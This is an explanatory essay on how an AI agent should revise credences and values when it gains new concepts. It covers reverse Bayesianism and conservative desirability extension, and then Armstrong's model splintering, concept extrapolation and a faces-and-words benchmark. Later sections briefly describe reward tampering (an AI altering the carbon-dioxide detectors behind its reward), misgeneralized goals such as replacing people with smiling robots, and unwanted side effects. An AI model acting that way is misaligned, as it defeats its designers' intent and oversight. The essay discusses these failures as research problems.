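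Indifference also has to be defined relative to a level of description. Suppose the agent realises that the furnace can run hot or cold, and that 90 per cent of diamond runs are hot but only 10 per cent of graphite runs are. It can be indifferent to heat both given diamond and given graphite. But it can't also be indifferent to heat given only that the run yields solid carbon, because a hot run is probably a diamond run. Hot runs have a desirability of (0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10)) / 0.5 = 8, and cold runs −8.

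The natural remedy is to apply indifference only to the finest of the old propositions. But the standard mathematical version of Jeffrey's theory, developed by Ethan Bolker, has no finest propositions, because every proposition can be divided further. Bradley agrees with two of his critics that this assumption fits poorly with a theory for limited agents. A designer could use a finite algebra and apply indifference to its finest propositions, but the results would depend on which distinctions the system happened to have already.

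### Inheriting the old value

Another supplement is to let the new kind that most resembles what the agent had in mind inherit the old value, and to judge the other kinds on their merits. Suppose 1 per cent of diamonds turn out to contain dangerous amounts of carbon-14, and the designers assign these a desirability of −90. Ordinary diamond inherits the old desirability of 10. The desirability of diamond in general is then 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−90) = 9, which breaks the rule. To keep diamond in general at 10, the agent would have to raise ordinary diamond to about 11, though it has learned nothing good about ordinary diamonds except that they aren't the dangerous kind.

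The right answer depends on what the old 10 meant. If it was an estimate for all diamonds, with an allowance for unforeseen problems, then a diamond known to be safe should be worth more than 10. If the agent had pictured only an ordinary diamond, the average should fall to 9. The number 10 alone does not resolve this ambiguity, which also arises in the case of the conservationist and the moth.

Bradley could defend the rule as he defended the old credence ratios, by treating the drop from 10 to 9 as a later step, taken after further enquiry. The rule would then apply only until the agent had formed a view about carbon-14, but the designers care about the view it holds afterwards.

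The reasons behind a value may be a better guide. Bradley observes that we often want a thing because of its properties, such as a pear because it is sweet. If an agent wants diamonds because they are hard, and carbon-13 diamonds are just as hard, it has a reason to value them equally. This assumes that the agent's goal includes its reasons, which is not true of AIXI-atomic, because its goal just counts type-6 tokens. Even when a goal does include reasons, properties can combine in unexpected ways. Bradley points out that someone who likes sweet pears may not want a sweet one that is discoloured, so what matters is their attitude to the combination.

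In an expansion, it is less clear where a new proposition should get its desirability. One option is to value fullerenes at the average of the old domain, which leaves the old values unchanged. On the scale with graphite at 0, the furnace agent would value them at 6. But the average depends on the agent's credences about the furnace. If good news about the furnace had already moved its credence in gem to 0.3 and in dust to 0.1, the average would be 10, and a fullerene would be worth as much as diamond dust. The agent could instead copy the value of the most similar old result, perhaps graphite, but it would need a way to measure similarity. Concept extrapolation is one attempt to extend a value on a basis like this. Karni and Vierø (2014) offer a different default, in which the agent assigns a utility to consequences it cannot yet imagine. The agent would have to choose that utility before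 knowing whether the new substance was a medicine or a poison.

### Caution

In a refinement, conservative extension rules out an agent that assumes the worst about anything unfamiliar, even though designers might prefer one. If diamond is worth 10 on average and the agent comes to distinguish two kinds, it can value one kind below 10 only if it values the other above 10.

In an expansion, the agent can give a new result any value, however low, but an extremely low value disrupts its choices as much as an extremely high one. Suppose fullerenes are at −1,000 on the scale with graphite at 0 and a gem at 30. A run with a 97 per cent chance of a gem and a 3 per cent chance of a fullerene is then worth 29.1 − 30 = −0.9, so the agent will choose certain graphite instead. A milder policy would give new results the value of the worst old one. The agent would then neither pursue fullerenes nor take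 special steps to avoid them. This is sensible only if the new result is no worse than the worst old one.

### Reading the value off the agent's dispositions

The agent may already have had an attitude to the new proposition before becoming aware of it. Mahtani argues that people often have dispositional attitudes to possibilities that have never occurred to them, which show in how surprised they would be to learn that the possibility was real. Her argument concerns belief, but a similar one can be made about desire. If an agent would be dismayed to receive a carbon-13 diamond, perhaps it disliked them all along.

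Bradley replies, in the case of belief, that a disposition may have nothing to do with reasons. He imagines that he has never heard of quetzals, but would accept even odds on any proposition about an unfamiliar thing whose name begins with "q". This does not mean he should have a credence of 0.5 that quetzals can fly. The point seems to apply at least as strongly to an AI system. Any system that can choose will show some disposition when someone first offers it carbon-12 or carbon-13, but the choice might reflect its intended goal or an accident of how it was built.

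### Leaving the new values open

The remaining option is to delay choosing a single value. Bradley defends a theory for agents with incomplete preferences. It requires only that the preferences be coherently extendable, meaning that the agent could fill the gaps without contradicting itself. A set of desirability functions can represent such an agent, which has a definite preference wherever all the functions agree.

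For isotopes, the set could start with every pair of values that averages to 10. This assumes nothing else about the values, but it is unhelpful because the set includes pairs like (−1,000, 1,020). A carbon-12 diamond is better than graphite under some pairs and worse under others, so an agent that knew the isotope would have no preference for diamond over graphite.

The designers could restore that preference by requiring every kind of diamond to be better than graphite. Each kind is then worth more than −10 and therefore less than 30. This condition is much weaker than indifference, and the agent will keep making diamonds whichever isotope it finds. But the condition is a value judgement about kinds of diamond, and the case of carbon-14 shows that it can be wrong.

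An agent with a set of values still has to act when the set's members disagree. It could use a cautious rule and choose the act whose worst value across the set is highest. Suppose the designers have narrowed the range for each isotope to between 0 and 20. A furnace that produces the two isotopes at random has a value of 10 according to every member, while a furnace that produces only carbon-12 or only carbon-13 has a worst value of 0. The cautious agent would therefore give something up to keep the isotopes mixed, although no member ranks the mixture above both pure kinds.

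Alternatively, the agent could adopt one member of the set for a single decision and remain uncommitted afterwards. Bradley proposed something like this for credences. Katie Steele objected that an agent that selects new credences at each step can end up with a sure loss. A similar problem arises for values. On Monday the agent adopts (20, 0) and gives up a point to exchange a carbon-13 diamond for a carbon-12 one. On Tuesday it adopts (0, 20) and gives up another point to change back.

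Bradley sees three possible replies to Steele. The agent could select its credences by a method that keeps successive choices consistent, it could keep its adopted credences until the whole decision problem is over, or it could accept that avoiding sure loss is only one consideration among several. He leans towards the third. He also thinks the risk of exploitation does not by itself make it rational to keep one's old preferences, so presumably he would not be persuaded that an AI should preserve its values merely to avoid exploitation. Keeping the adopted values for the whole problem would stop the agent from paying to switch back and forth, but a diamond maximizer that runs for years may face one decision problem with no obvious end.

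The agent could also ask its designers about isotopes and remove members of the set as they answered. If they accept that diamond should stay at 10, conservative extension saves them one question, because once they have valued carbon-12 diamond at 12, carbon-13 diamond must be worth 8. With ten new distinctions, they would still have to supply 1,023 of the 1,024 values.

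## When does keeping the old ratios give the wrong answer?

Reverse Bayesianism and conservative desirability extension don't determine most of the new credences and desirabilities. Critics of reverse Bayesianism argue that even the numbers it does fix can be wrong. An old proposition may have more than one plausible counterpart among the new ones, and a new concept may be evidence about propositions the agent already had. The critics write about credence, but both problems also apply to desirability.

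### The other tenant and the other tails

In Mahtani's problem of counterparts, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. She hears someone singing in the shower and has a credence of 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Bob is the only tenant she has thought of, so her credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then she realizes there might be another tenant.

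If all her old ratios must stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely. But the other tenant isn't Bob, so any credence she gave him would make "a tenant" more likely than "Bob". The rule therefore forces her to give the new possibility zero credence.

Bradley accepts the objection and shows how general it is. Suppose an agent thinks that exactly one of L and R is true and gives each some credence. It then conceives of a third possibility, M, which is incompatible with both. As an expansion of {L, R}, the discovery must leave the ratio of L to R unchanged:

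P⁺(L) / P⁺(R) = P(L) / P(R).

But the discovery is also a refinement of {L, not-L}, because "not-L" now divides into R and M. So the ratio of L to not-L must stay the same too:

P⁺(L) / P⁺(not-L) = P(L) / P(not-L).

Before the discovery, R and not-L were equivalent, so the right-hand sides are equal and P⁺(not-L) = P⁺(R). After the discovery, P⁺(not-L) = P⁺(R) + P⁺(M), so P⁺(M) must be zero. Limiting the rule to incompatible propositions would not change this result, because the proof compares only incompatible pairs.

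The guest could avoid this problem by treating every such discovery as an expansion. The landlord and Bob would remain equally likely, and "a tenant" would become more likely than before, which seems right. But this policy fails in another of Mahtani's cases. Someone about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed thinks the tails side always shows a lion, so he gives "tails" and "lion" 0.5 each. He then learns that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If heads and lion had to remain equally likely, his credence in tails, which now also includes Stonehenge, would rise above 0.5, although he knows the coin is fair.

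If we give the new possibility 0.2 in each case, the sensible credences are these:

| Shower | Credence | Coin | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 0.4 | Heads | 0.5 |
| Bob | 0.4 | Lion | 0.3 |
| Other tenant | 0.2 | Stonehenge | 0.2 |
| Any tenant | 0.6 | Tails | 0.5 |

Before their discoveries, the two people had the same credences in propositions with the same logical relations, so no rule that uses only those credences and relations can give the right answer for both people.

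### Choosing an embedding

Because of cases like these, Roussos wants the agent to choose an embedding before applying the ratio rule. Bradley writes out two of the possible embeddings, using lowercase letters for the new propositions.

| Old proposition | Expansion map | Refinement map |
|---|---|---|
| L | l | l |
| R | r | m or r |
| L or R (certain) | l or r | l or m or r (certain) |
| L and R (impossible) | impossible | impossible |

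Under the expansion map, the ratio of l to r must equal the old ratio of L to R. Under the refinement map, the ratio of l to "m or r" must equal that same old ratio. Each requirement alone allows m to have some credence, so the contradiction arises only when an agent uses both maps at once.

The two maps treat "not" differently. In the old algebra, R was the same proposition as not-L. The refinement map sends that proposition to "m or r", which is everything other than l, so "not-L" keeps its literal meaning. The expansion map sends it to r alone, so an agent that uses this map must read its old attitude to "not-L" as an attitude to R.

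Mahtani warned defenders of the ratio rule against saying that every growth in awareness creates a new set of propositions, because the rule would then have no content. Embeddings raise a similar worry, because an agent that may choose any map can justify either set of numbers. Roussos proposes that the agent choose conservatively, keeping its earlier reasoning about the structure of its possibilities except where the discovery has disturbed it.

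This proposal seems to give the right answers in both examples. Someone who knows about coins has reasoned that the two sides of a fair coin are equally likely, and the Stonehenge possibility doesn't change that. The guest had reasoned that only two people could be in the shower, and learning of the other tenant undermines that reasoning. But Roussos describes the proposal as partial, and an AI system whose designers hadn't recorded any such reasoning would need another way to find its embedding.

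### The value of "not diamond"

The same choice arises for values when an agent that knows only diamond and graphite discovers fullerenes. Before the discovery, "not diamond" was equivalent to "graphite", so the old value of "not diamond" could now belong to graphite alone or to graphite and fullerenes together.

On the scale with the tautology at 0, the furnace agent put diamond at 9 and graphite at −6. Suppose it gives fullerenes a credence of 0.2 and likes them as much as it used to like a gem, at 24. Conservative extension then gives different results under the two maps:

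| Result | Old P | Old V | P⁺, expansion | V⁺, expansion | P⁺, refinement | V⁺, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.4 | 9 | 0.32 | 3 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Graphite | 0.6 | −6 | 0.48 | −12 | 0.4 | −21 |
| Fullerene | – | – | 0.2 | 24 | 0.2 | 24 |

Under the expansion map, diamond and graphite both fall by 6 points because the agent now hopes for something better, and diamond stays 15 points ahead of graphite. Under the refinement map, "graphite or fullerene" must average −6. Since fullerenes are far above −6, graphite has to drop to −21, which doubles diamond's lead over it to 30 points. If the agent could give up 20 points to turn graphite into diamond, it would refuse under the expansion map and accept under the refinement map, even though it has learned nothing about graphite in either case.

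The right map depends on why the agent assigned −6 to graphite. If it disliked graphite for being soft, the −6 applies only to graphite and the expansion map is correct. But the designers of a diamond maximizer presumably want diamond and regard everything else as equally worthless. In that case the −6 applies to everything that isn't diamond, so graphite and fullerenes should both be at −6. The refinement map allows this, but guarantees it only with a further assumption of indifference. The expansion map loses the information that the −6 applied to everything except diamond, so an agent built to want only diamond could end up preferring fullerenes.

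Beliefs and values may need different maps. The agent's credence in graphite might come from years of measuring graphite, which favours expansion, while its value for graphite comes from a goal that mentions only diamond. Mixing the maps is arithmetically possible. With the credences from the expansion map, the agent could put diamond at 10.2 and both other results at −4.8, which preserves the 15-point gap and keeps the tautology at 0. To choose the right map for each attitude, the designers would have to know where that attitude came from.

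### Is every discovery a refinement?

De Canson (2024) argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that awareness only ever grows by refinement. If so, there is no choice between maps to make. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems. Novels and poems aren't the only possibilities, and an algebra contains the negation of everything in it, so this person must also have an attitude to "neither a novel nor poems". When she hears of short stories, that proposition divides into "short stories" and "something else still".

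Philosophers call a proposition like "neither a novel nor poems" a catch-all. Many reject catch-alls because they think an agent has no basis for assigning a credence to something it can't describe. De Canson replies that agents often do have a basis. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, the book probably isn't a novel or poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed can be fairly confident that the truth is something nobody has yet formulated. Agents also often struggle to assign credences to propositions they fully understand.

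She concludes that standard Bayesian theory can represent every kind of awareness growth without amendment. Every old proposition survives, so its counterpart is never in question. But she treats the norms for the new credences separately, so her argument does not show that the ratio rule is right or that agents can do without one.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, allow that an agent may have a catch-all but doubt that rationality requires one.

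Suppose the furnace agent starts with a credence of 0.4 in diamond, 0.5 in graphite and 0.1 in the catch-all, "something else". Fullerenes can then take part of the 0.1 without changing the credences in diamond and graphite. Their value is also limited, because fullerenes and whatever remains of "something else" must average to the value that "something else" had before. But if the agent was certain that the run would yield diamond or graphite, the catch-all has a credence of zero, and so does every part of it. In that case, the zero in Mahtani's proof follows from ordinary probability theory and the agent's excessive confidence in its list.

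### When a new concept is evidence

A catch-all doesn't help with Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, some of which are plain refinements. In one, a filmgoer doesn't know whether her local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to her that a film's language can be easy or difficult. She has always thought the owner simple-minded, so she expects the language to be easy. She also associates easy language with thrillers, so she now thinks a thriller is more likely than she did before.

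Suppose she began with 0.5 for each genre and thinks that 80 per cent of thrillers and 40 per cent of comedies have easy language. If she keeps the old ratio, her credence in easy language is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. She then raises this to 0.9 because of what she knows about the owner. Thrillers account for two thirds of her credence in easy language and a quarter of her credence in difficult language, so her credence in a thriller becomes 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.625. The ratio of thriller to comedy has changed from 1:1 to 5:3.

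A defender of the ratio rule might say that she was reasoning badly before, since she already knew about the owner. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't have drawn the conclusion from that fact without the concept of language difficulty.

They also give counterexamples that involve expansion. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house when she had said she would be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for him. He now finds an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship. Similarly, nineteenth-century physicists had considered whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's speed, but they hadn't considered Einstein's special theory of relativity. The theory changed their relative confidence in the answers.

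Steele and Stefánsson consider it ad hoc to object that "the speed of light is the same for every observer" was a different proposition before Einstein. That objection would also leave the ratio rule with little interest, since a defender could explain away any violation by saying that the propositions had changed.

### Awareness Rigidity

A more modest rule, which preserves only the credences conditional on the old theories, might still work in the physics example. Suppose the physicists had a credence of 0.1 that the speed of light is constant, meaning the same for every observer. They then give a credence of 0.5 to special relativity, which implies that it is constant. Conditional on the older theories, their credence in a constant speed is still 0.1, as the rule requires. Their overall credence is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, so the ratio of "constant" to "not constant" has gone from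 1:9 to 11:9.

The physicists have obeyed a rule that Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity, P⁺(A|D) = P(A), where D is the old domain. This rule differs from the ratio rule here because the old proposition "the speed is constant" is also true in the new possibility. Such cases cannot arise in Karni and Vierø's framework, because each new state in it is incompatible with every old one.

In a refinement, however, D covers everything, so Awareness Rigidity requires every old credence to stay the same, including the filmgoer's credence of 0.5 in a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson therefore reject Awareness Rigidity as a general rule, though they leave open whether it holds for expansions. They see no clear line between the credences that a new concept affects and those it doesn't affect. Each possibility the filmgoer considers now includes a level of language, so even "thriller" covers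 a different set of possibilities.

The rule for desirabilities, V⁺(A|D) = V(A), has the same weakness. Suppose the furnace agent has always known that it must shut the vents to make diamond. When it acquires the concept of carbon monoxide, it can work out that diamond runs are the most likely to poison the workers. It has made no new observation, and the concept only divides the old possibilities. Conservative extension therefore requires it to value diamond as much as before, even though its designers would want the value to fall at once.

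### The restricted rule

Steele and Stefánsson still think the ratio rule holds when a discovery is irrelevant to the propositions in question. Mahtani reports the exact condition from a 2019 draft of their paper. Let N be the disjunction of all the new propositions. The ratio of A's probability to B's must stay the same if A and B are both incompatible with N, or if their ratio given N after the discovery equals their old ratio.

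This works for the shower because the landlord and Bob are both incompatible with "the other tenant", so they remain equally likely, while the probability of "a tenant" can rise. The rule gives the wrong answer for the coin. Heads and lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the rule keeps them equally likely and lets the probability of tails rise above 0.5. Mahtani notes that Steele and Stefánsson designed the rule for pure expansions and pure refinements, and that these cases are neither.

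But the isotopes are a pure refinement, and the restricted rule barely constrains the agent in this case. The new propositions are "carbon-12 diamond" and "carbon-13 diamond", so N is "diamond". Diamond is compatible with N, and graphite is impossible given N, so neither condition holds for diamond and graphite. The rule therefore lets the agent become more confident of making diamond merely because it has heard that diamond comes in two kinds.

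The filmgoer's case is worse because the condition becomes circular, requiring her to keep her old ratio if she has kept it. "Easy language" and "difficult language" cover every possibility, so N is certain, and her ratio of thriller to comedy given N is her new ratio.

### Separating awareness from information

Bradley would handle the cinema in two steps. The filmgoer first becomes aware of language levels and keeps her credence in each genre at 0.5. She then draws an inference from what she knows about the owner and ends at 0.625. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step. She learns nothing between the two steps, so her credences would have to change spontaneously.

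The objection is weaker when information does arrive. Piermont's patient, for example, hears in one conversation that disease C has two variants and that his tests rule one of them out. Bradley's two steps work here, because the patient can divide his credence in C between the variants and then conditionalise on the test result. Modelling the awareness and the evidence together gives the same final credences. Bradley's first step can therefore help explain those credences even if the patient never held the intermediate ones.

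A drawback of modelling awareness growth and learning together is that the model can fit almost any change in credences. Suppose an agent's credences in diamond and graphite go from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.6 and 0.4. Perhaps it became aware of a new property, which every diamond run and four in nine graphite runs have, and at the same time learned that this run has it. Multiplying each old credence by the share of runs with the property gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and 0.6 × 4/9 ≈ 0.267, which are in the ratio 3:2, as the new credences are. For any finite list of possibilities, we can explain any change this way unless it raises a credence from zero. So we can't tell whether an AI system obeyed the ratio rule by comparing its credences before and after a discovery, unless we also know what evidence came with the discovery.

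### What betting and accuracy arguments can show

Bayesians defend conditionalisation by arguing that agents who update in any other way can expect to make worse bets or hold less accurate beliefs. Pettigrew (2022), in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, applied six of these arguments to awareness growth. All six support conditionalisation when an agent learns something, but they lead to different conclusions about what the agent should do when it gains a concept.

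According to two of the arguments, an agent should choose the plan for updating that has the highest expected value under its old credences. To calculate this, it needs to know what evidence it would receive in each possible world. Its old possibilities don't specify which concepts it will acquire, so it can't do the calculation, and these arguments therefore place no limits on its new credences.

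Two others show that an agent's old credences should be a weighted average of the credences it might adopt later. Otherwise someone could sell it a series of bets that is certain to lose money, or other credences would be more accurate whatever happened. This constraint is weak enough that an agent with a credence of 1/2 that its friend Jan is on the left may plan to move to 5/12 if it learns to divide the left into socialists and communists, as long as it also plans to move to 7/12 if it learns to divide the right. Stefánsson and Steele argue for much stricter requirements on the awareness growth an agent anticipates.

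In the remaining two arguments, the agent uses its old credences to judge which new ones are best. In a refinement, the old credences come out best, so the agent should keep them. In an expansion, this method gives no answer, because the old credences don't cover all the possibilities. Pettigrew does find a reason to change them. An agent with credences of 0.4 in diamond and 0.6 in graphite would pay 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if the run yields diamond, and 60p for one that pays £1 if it yields graphite. Together the tickets break even unless the run yields a fullerene, in which case the agent loses £1. Once the agent has thought of fullerenes, it can see that its old credences expose it to a possible loss with no possible gain. This is a reason to give fullerenes some credence, but not to keep the ratio between its credences in diamond and graphite.

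Pettigrew thinks that even in a refinement, the argument for keeping the old credences works only while the agent still trusts them. Suppose an agent knows nothing about Jan, and only for that reason gives credence 1/3 to each of three possibilities: that she is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. It then learns that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals. It may decide that it would have given each of the four positions 1/4 had it known about them from the start, and so raise its credence that Jan is a liberal to 1/2. Pettigrew considers this rational, and he thinks no norm determines when an agent should stop trusting its old credences.

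That permission is risky for an agent that keeps gaining concepts. Suppose a diamond maximizer starts with credence 0.5 in diamond and 0.5 in graphite. It then learns ten distinctions that divide diamond into 1,024 kinds, and spreads its credence evenly over those kinds and graphite. Its credence in diamond rises to 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999, although it has learned nothing about how its furnace works. It would then see almost no reason to improve the furnace.

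## What do model splintering and concept extrapolation propose?

Armstrong starts from an agent's goal, whereas the rules for awareness growth start from its old attitudes and specify how many of them it should keep when it gains a new concept. When the agent's model changes, there may be several reasonable ways to extend a goal that was clear in the situations it was written for. Armstrong wants the agent to notice this and respond sensibly. His framework is looser than Jeffrey's or Karni and Vierø's, but he and his colleagues have tested parts of it on working systems.

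Suppose the ancient Greeks had built an AI and Homer had told it to increase people's honour. Honour covered reputation, chastity, vengeance and the right to go first, among other things. Homer's contemporaries would probably have seen these as a single thing. They no longer go together, so the AI would now have to decide which of them to increase. Armstrong thinks the concept of gender is now splintering in the same way, and that the concept of happiness probably will too.

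### Models and refinements

Armstrong describes a model as a set of features F, a set of environments E and a probability distribution Q. Features are the properties the model can describe, such as the temperature of a gas or the colour of an object. Environments are the combinations of feature values that the model is meant to cover. Q gives the probability of some feature values conditional on others. For example, Newtonian mechanics has features like mass and velocity, and its environments exclude speeds close to that of light.

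The limits matter because Armstrong wants to describe the move from one imperfect model to another without referring to a perfect one. AIXI would move from classical to quantum physics by raising the probabilities of some programs and lowering others, as it does after every observation. Nothing in its calculations would mark this change as one that could damage its goal. Armstrong notes that Jeffrey's theory, which also doesn't require complete descriptions of the world, is close in spirit to his own.

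For example, a sorting machine in a diamond workshop might have a model M with one feature, whether a stone is hard. The environments are the stones the workshop has made so far, and Q assigns probability 0.4 to a hard stone and 0.6 to a soft one. The reward R is 1 for a hard stone and 0 for a soft one.

The machine then learns about isotopes. Its new model M* has two features, hardness and isotope, and so four kinds of stone. Ignoring the isotope maps each new kind back to an old one. M* is a refinement of M if a map like this reaches every old environment and the new probabilities, translated back into the old terms, are at least as good as the old ones, where "good" can mean accurate or simple. A refinement can change the old probabilities, so it can break the ratio rule. Armstrong's refinements also include many changes that decision theorists would call expansions, because M* may contain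 environments that map to nothing in M.

A refactoring of R is a reward on the new features that gives each new kind of stone the reward of the old kind it maps to. When the new features include isotopes, there is only one refactoring, which gives hard stones 1 and soft stones 0, whichever isotope they contain. The old reward carries over unambiguously only because the definition makes the machine indifferent to isotopes.

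### When a reward splinters

So far, every hard stone in the workshop has been clear and every soft one opaque. Now the machine adds clarity to its features and begins to receive stones from elsewhere, some of which break the pattern.

| Stone | Hard | Clear | Reward for hardness | Reward for clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear diamond | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Graphite | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| Black diamond | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
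| Amber | no | yes | 0 | 1 |

Both rewards are refactorings of R because they agree with R on every stone the workshop had made. Any weighted average of the two is also a refactoring. On Armstrong's definition, the new model has splintered R because R has several natural refactorings that disagree about black diamonds and amber. In a more technical version, posted in August 2020, he says that a reward splinters unless it has exactly one natural refactoring, so a reward with none splinters too.

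Armstrong admits only "natural" candidates, meaning those that are simple in terms of the new features. Without this restriction, a reward for every hard stone except the next one to arrive would also count, because it fits the workshop's past perfectly, and every reward would splinter all the time. He concedes that the definition is full of vague words, since he doesn't settle what counts as simple or how much disagreement is too much, and he suggests speaking of degrees of splintering. The choice of features also affects whether a reward splinters. He points out that it makes a big difference whether a model records temperature or the departure from a standard temperature.

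Simplicity can also favour the wrong candidate. A commenter on Armstrong's proposal imagined a factory manager who keeps one sample of each product in a display case for visitors. The sorting robot should leave the samples alone, but "sort everything except those two" is the kind of rule the naturalness condition excludes.

New features don't always cause splintering. If the machine had added clarity as a feature while every stone still fitted the pattern, the two rewards would have been the same for everything it might encounter.

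The order in which the machine meets new stones and adds new features can affect whether it detects an ambiguity in its reward. Suppose it meets the foreign stones while hardness is still its only feature. It would naturally extend its reward to hard stones everywhere. When it adds clarity later, this reward already assigns a definite value to black diamonds, so the machine finds nothing ambiguous. But the designers' examples never favoured hardness over clarity. To catch such cases, Armstrong wants the agent to compare each new model directly with the model of its training environment. An agent that compared each new model only with the latest version of its reward could settle a question about values without detecting the ambiguity.

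Features can splinter too. Armstrong reduces this to the case of rewards by defining a reward that equals 1 whenever the feature has a certain value. If that reward splinters, so does the feature. His example is total mass, in the move from Newtonian mechanics to special relativity. Suppose a box holds two particles, each with a rest mass of 1, flying in opposite directions at 60 per cent of the speed of light. In Newtonian mechanics, their total mass is 2. In relativity, their separate rest masses add up to 2, but the pair as a single system has a rest mass of 2.5, because that figure includes their kinetic energy. At everyday speeds the two figures are almost equal. An agent that wanted the total mass in the box to be 2 would have to choose between these two definitions of total mass.

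### Generalised models

In *Generalised models as a category* and later posts, Armstrong simplifies the framework and makes it more flexible. He eventually drops the set of environments, since a model can exclude a combination of features by giving it probability zero. He also replaces the map between models with a relation between their worlds, where a world assigns a value to every feature. The relation can link any number of worlds in one model to any number in the other. His original map required every old environment to have a counterpart, but a relation can also describe a change in which old worlds merge or disappear.

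The two models fit together perfectly if no set of worlds in either one is more probable than the set it is linked to in the other. Armstrong proves that two such models are views of one underlying model that has the features of both. Newtonian mechanics and relativity don't fit perfectly, because they disagree slightly even where both work well. *Generalised models*, a later post in the series, therefore defines the distance between two models as the smallest total change to their probabilities that would make them fit perfectly.

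Suppose the old model gives 0.4 to hard stones and 0.6 to soft ones. The new model gives 0.3 to clear diamond, 0.2 to black diamond and 0.5 to graphite, so its hard stones have 0.5. Moving 0.1 from soft to hard in the old model would make the two models fit. That changes two numbers by 0.1 each, so the distance is 0.2. If the new model had given 0.1 to black diamond and 0.6 to graphite, the distance would have been zero.

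This measures how far two models differ on the facts, but it leaves out rewards. It also assumes that someone has already supplied the relation.

*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, which a category theorist posted in May 2022, argues that the framework is not yet fit for serious mathematics because Armstrong offers several conditions on relations between models and doesn't settle on one. An ordinary Bayesian update, which removes worlds, satisfies none of them unless one reads the relation backwards. The critic also finds it odd that a relation treats worlds as either compatible or not when everything else in a model is probabilistic, and suggests connecting two models by a joint probability distribution over the features of both. When another reader offered to develop the theory, Armstrong replied that he would work on practical cases first and then see whether the formalism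 helped.

### What should the agent do?

Once a reward has splintered, the agent can list the candidate rewards and ask a person to choose between them. The workshop's owners, for example, probably know whether they want black diamonds. Armstrong thinks splintering is a good signal for when to ask, since human answers are slow and expensive.

Sometimes nobody knows whether a concept applies to a new case. Most happy people have friends, health, memories and a sense of who they are, so it is unclear whether a being with no sense of identity could be happy. Armstrong thinks this question has no existing answer and that people will have to choose one. He wants an AI to distinguish such cases from those where people have a view they haven't yet expressed, because asking more questions helps only when people already have a view.

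In the meantime, the agent should be cautious, and more cautious the more its reward has splintered. A similar proposal, inverse reward design, treats the reward in training as evidence of what the designers wanted. The agent considers every reward that fits the evidence and judges each act by the lowest score it gets under any of them, as did the cautious agent that kept its isotopes mixed. Suppose the candidate rewards are hardness and clarity, and the workshop can make one clear diamond or three black ones. The clear diamond scores 1 under both, while the black diamonds score 3 for hardness and 0 for clarity, so the agent makes the clear diamond. An agent that maximised the average of the two scores would make the black diamonds, which average 1.5. Armstrong's "prudent" agent in a later experiment used the average.

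If all the candidates ignore something, no rule for combining them will help. An AI that learned from examples of happy and sad people might replace everyone with smiling robots, because none of its examples showed that the people had to be human. Armstrong proposes penalising departures from what was normal in training. One version adds α log Q(e) to the reward for an outcome e, where α is a positive constant and Q(e) is the outcome's probability. If α is 1 and the logarithm is natural, an outcome with a probability of 0.4 loses about 0.9 points, and one with a probability of one in a million loses about 14.

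He considers this almost certainly too restrictive. The date is a feature too, so the penalty would apply to anything the agent did after training ended. Designers could list the features that are free to vary and add robots to the training data as examples of what they don't want. But both fixes require the designers to foresee the problem, and an agent that could detect splintering was supposed to depend less on their foresight.

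### One problem or many?

In March 2022, Armstrong and his colleague Rebecca Gorman named the solution "concept extrapolation". When a concept has splintered, concept extrapolation carries it from one world model to another. Value extrapolation is the special case in which the concept is a goal. In *Concept extrapolation*, a guide to his main posts on the subject, Armstrong mentions extending the concept of a human being to a model made of quantum fields. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues argue in *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) that AI alignment is impossible without concept extrapolation.

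Armstrong goes further and claims that most problems in AI safety are cases of splintering. One example is wireheading, in which an AI interferes with its own reward signal. Suppose an AI's reward depends on how little carbon dioxide detectors around the world measure in the air. "The air contains less carbon dioxide" and "the detectors report less carbon dioxide" agree as long as nobody tampers with the detectors. An AI that can imagine tampering with them has a model in which one statement can be true while the other is false, and it could recognise that its reward is ambiguous.

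Armstrong treats side effects similarly. Attainable utility preservation, a method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, discourages an AI from changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. This keeps the AI's power and side effects small in ordinary situations, but Armstrong argues that in unusual ones the measure no longer tracks either. He also doubts that any purely formal measure would be enough. For example, a conveyor belt might be carrying a vase that will fall off the end and smash, or sushi that someone at the end is about to eat. The AI should take the vase off the belt but leave the sushi there, and it can tell the two cases apart only if it knows what people want from vases and sushi.

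Describing these problems as model splintering helps sort them, but it is weak evidence that one method will solve them all. Armstrong himself warns that a cure for everything cures nothing. He also grants that one can describe the failures without splintering. For example, the concept of power may stay the same in unusual situations while only its correlation with attainable utility breaks down. An AI can detect wireheading through splintering only if its model already distinguishes the air from the detectors.

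### Faces and words

By the time of the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong was working on the idea at a company called Aligned AI. The company's first test for it used pictures of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every unsmiling face has "SAD". An ordinary image classifier trained on these might learn to read the word and ignore the face. The designers might have wanted it to classify by the word or by the face, and the labels are consistent with both.

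*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* sets the task of producing two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. The algorithm may also use unlabelled pictures, some of which pair a smile with "SAD" or the reverse. The task gets harder as the share of these mismatched pictures, called the mix rate, falls. An algorithm that learned to classify only the word, and used that classifier for both tasks, would get every word and half the expressions right, for a score of 0.75. A reader who wanted to organise a contest gave the company's score to beat as 0.92.

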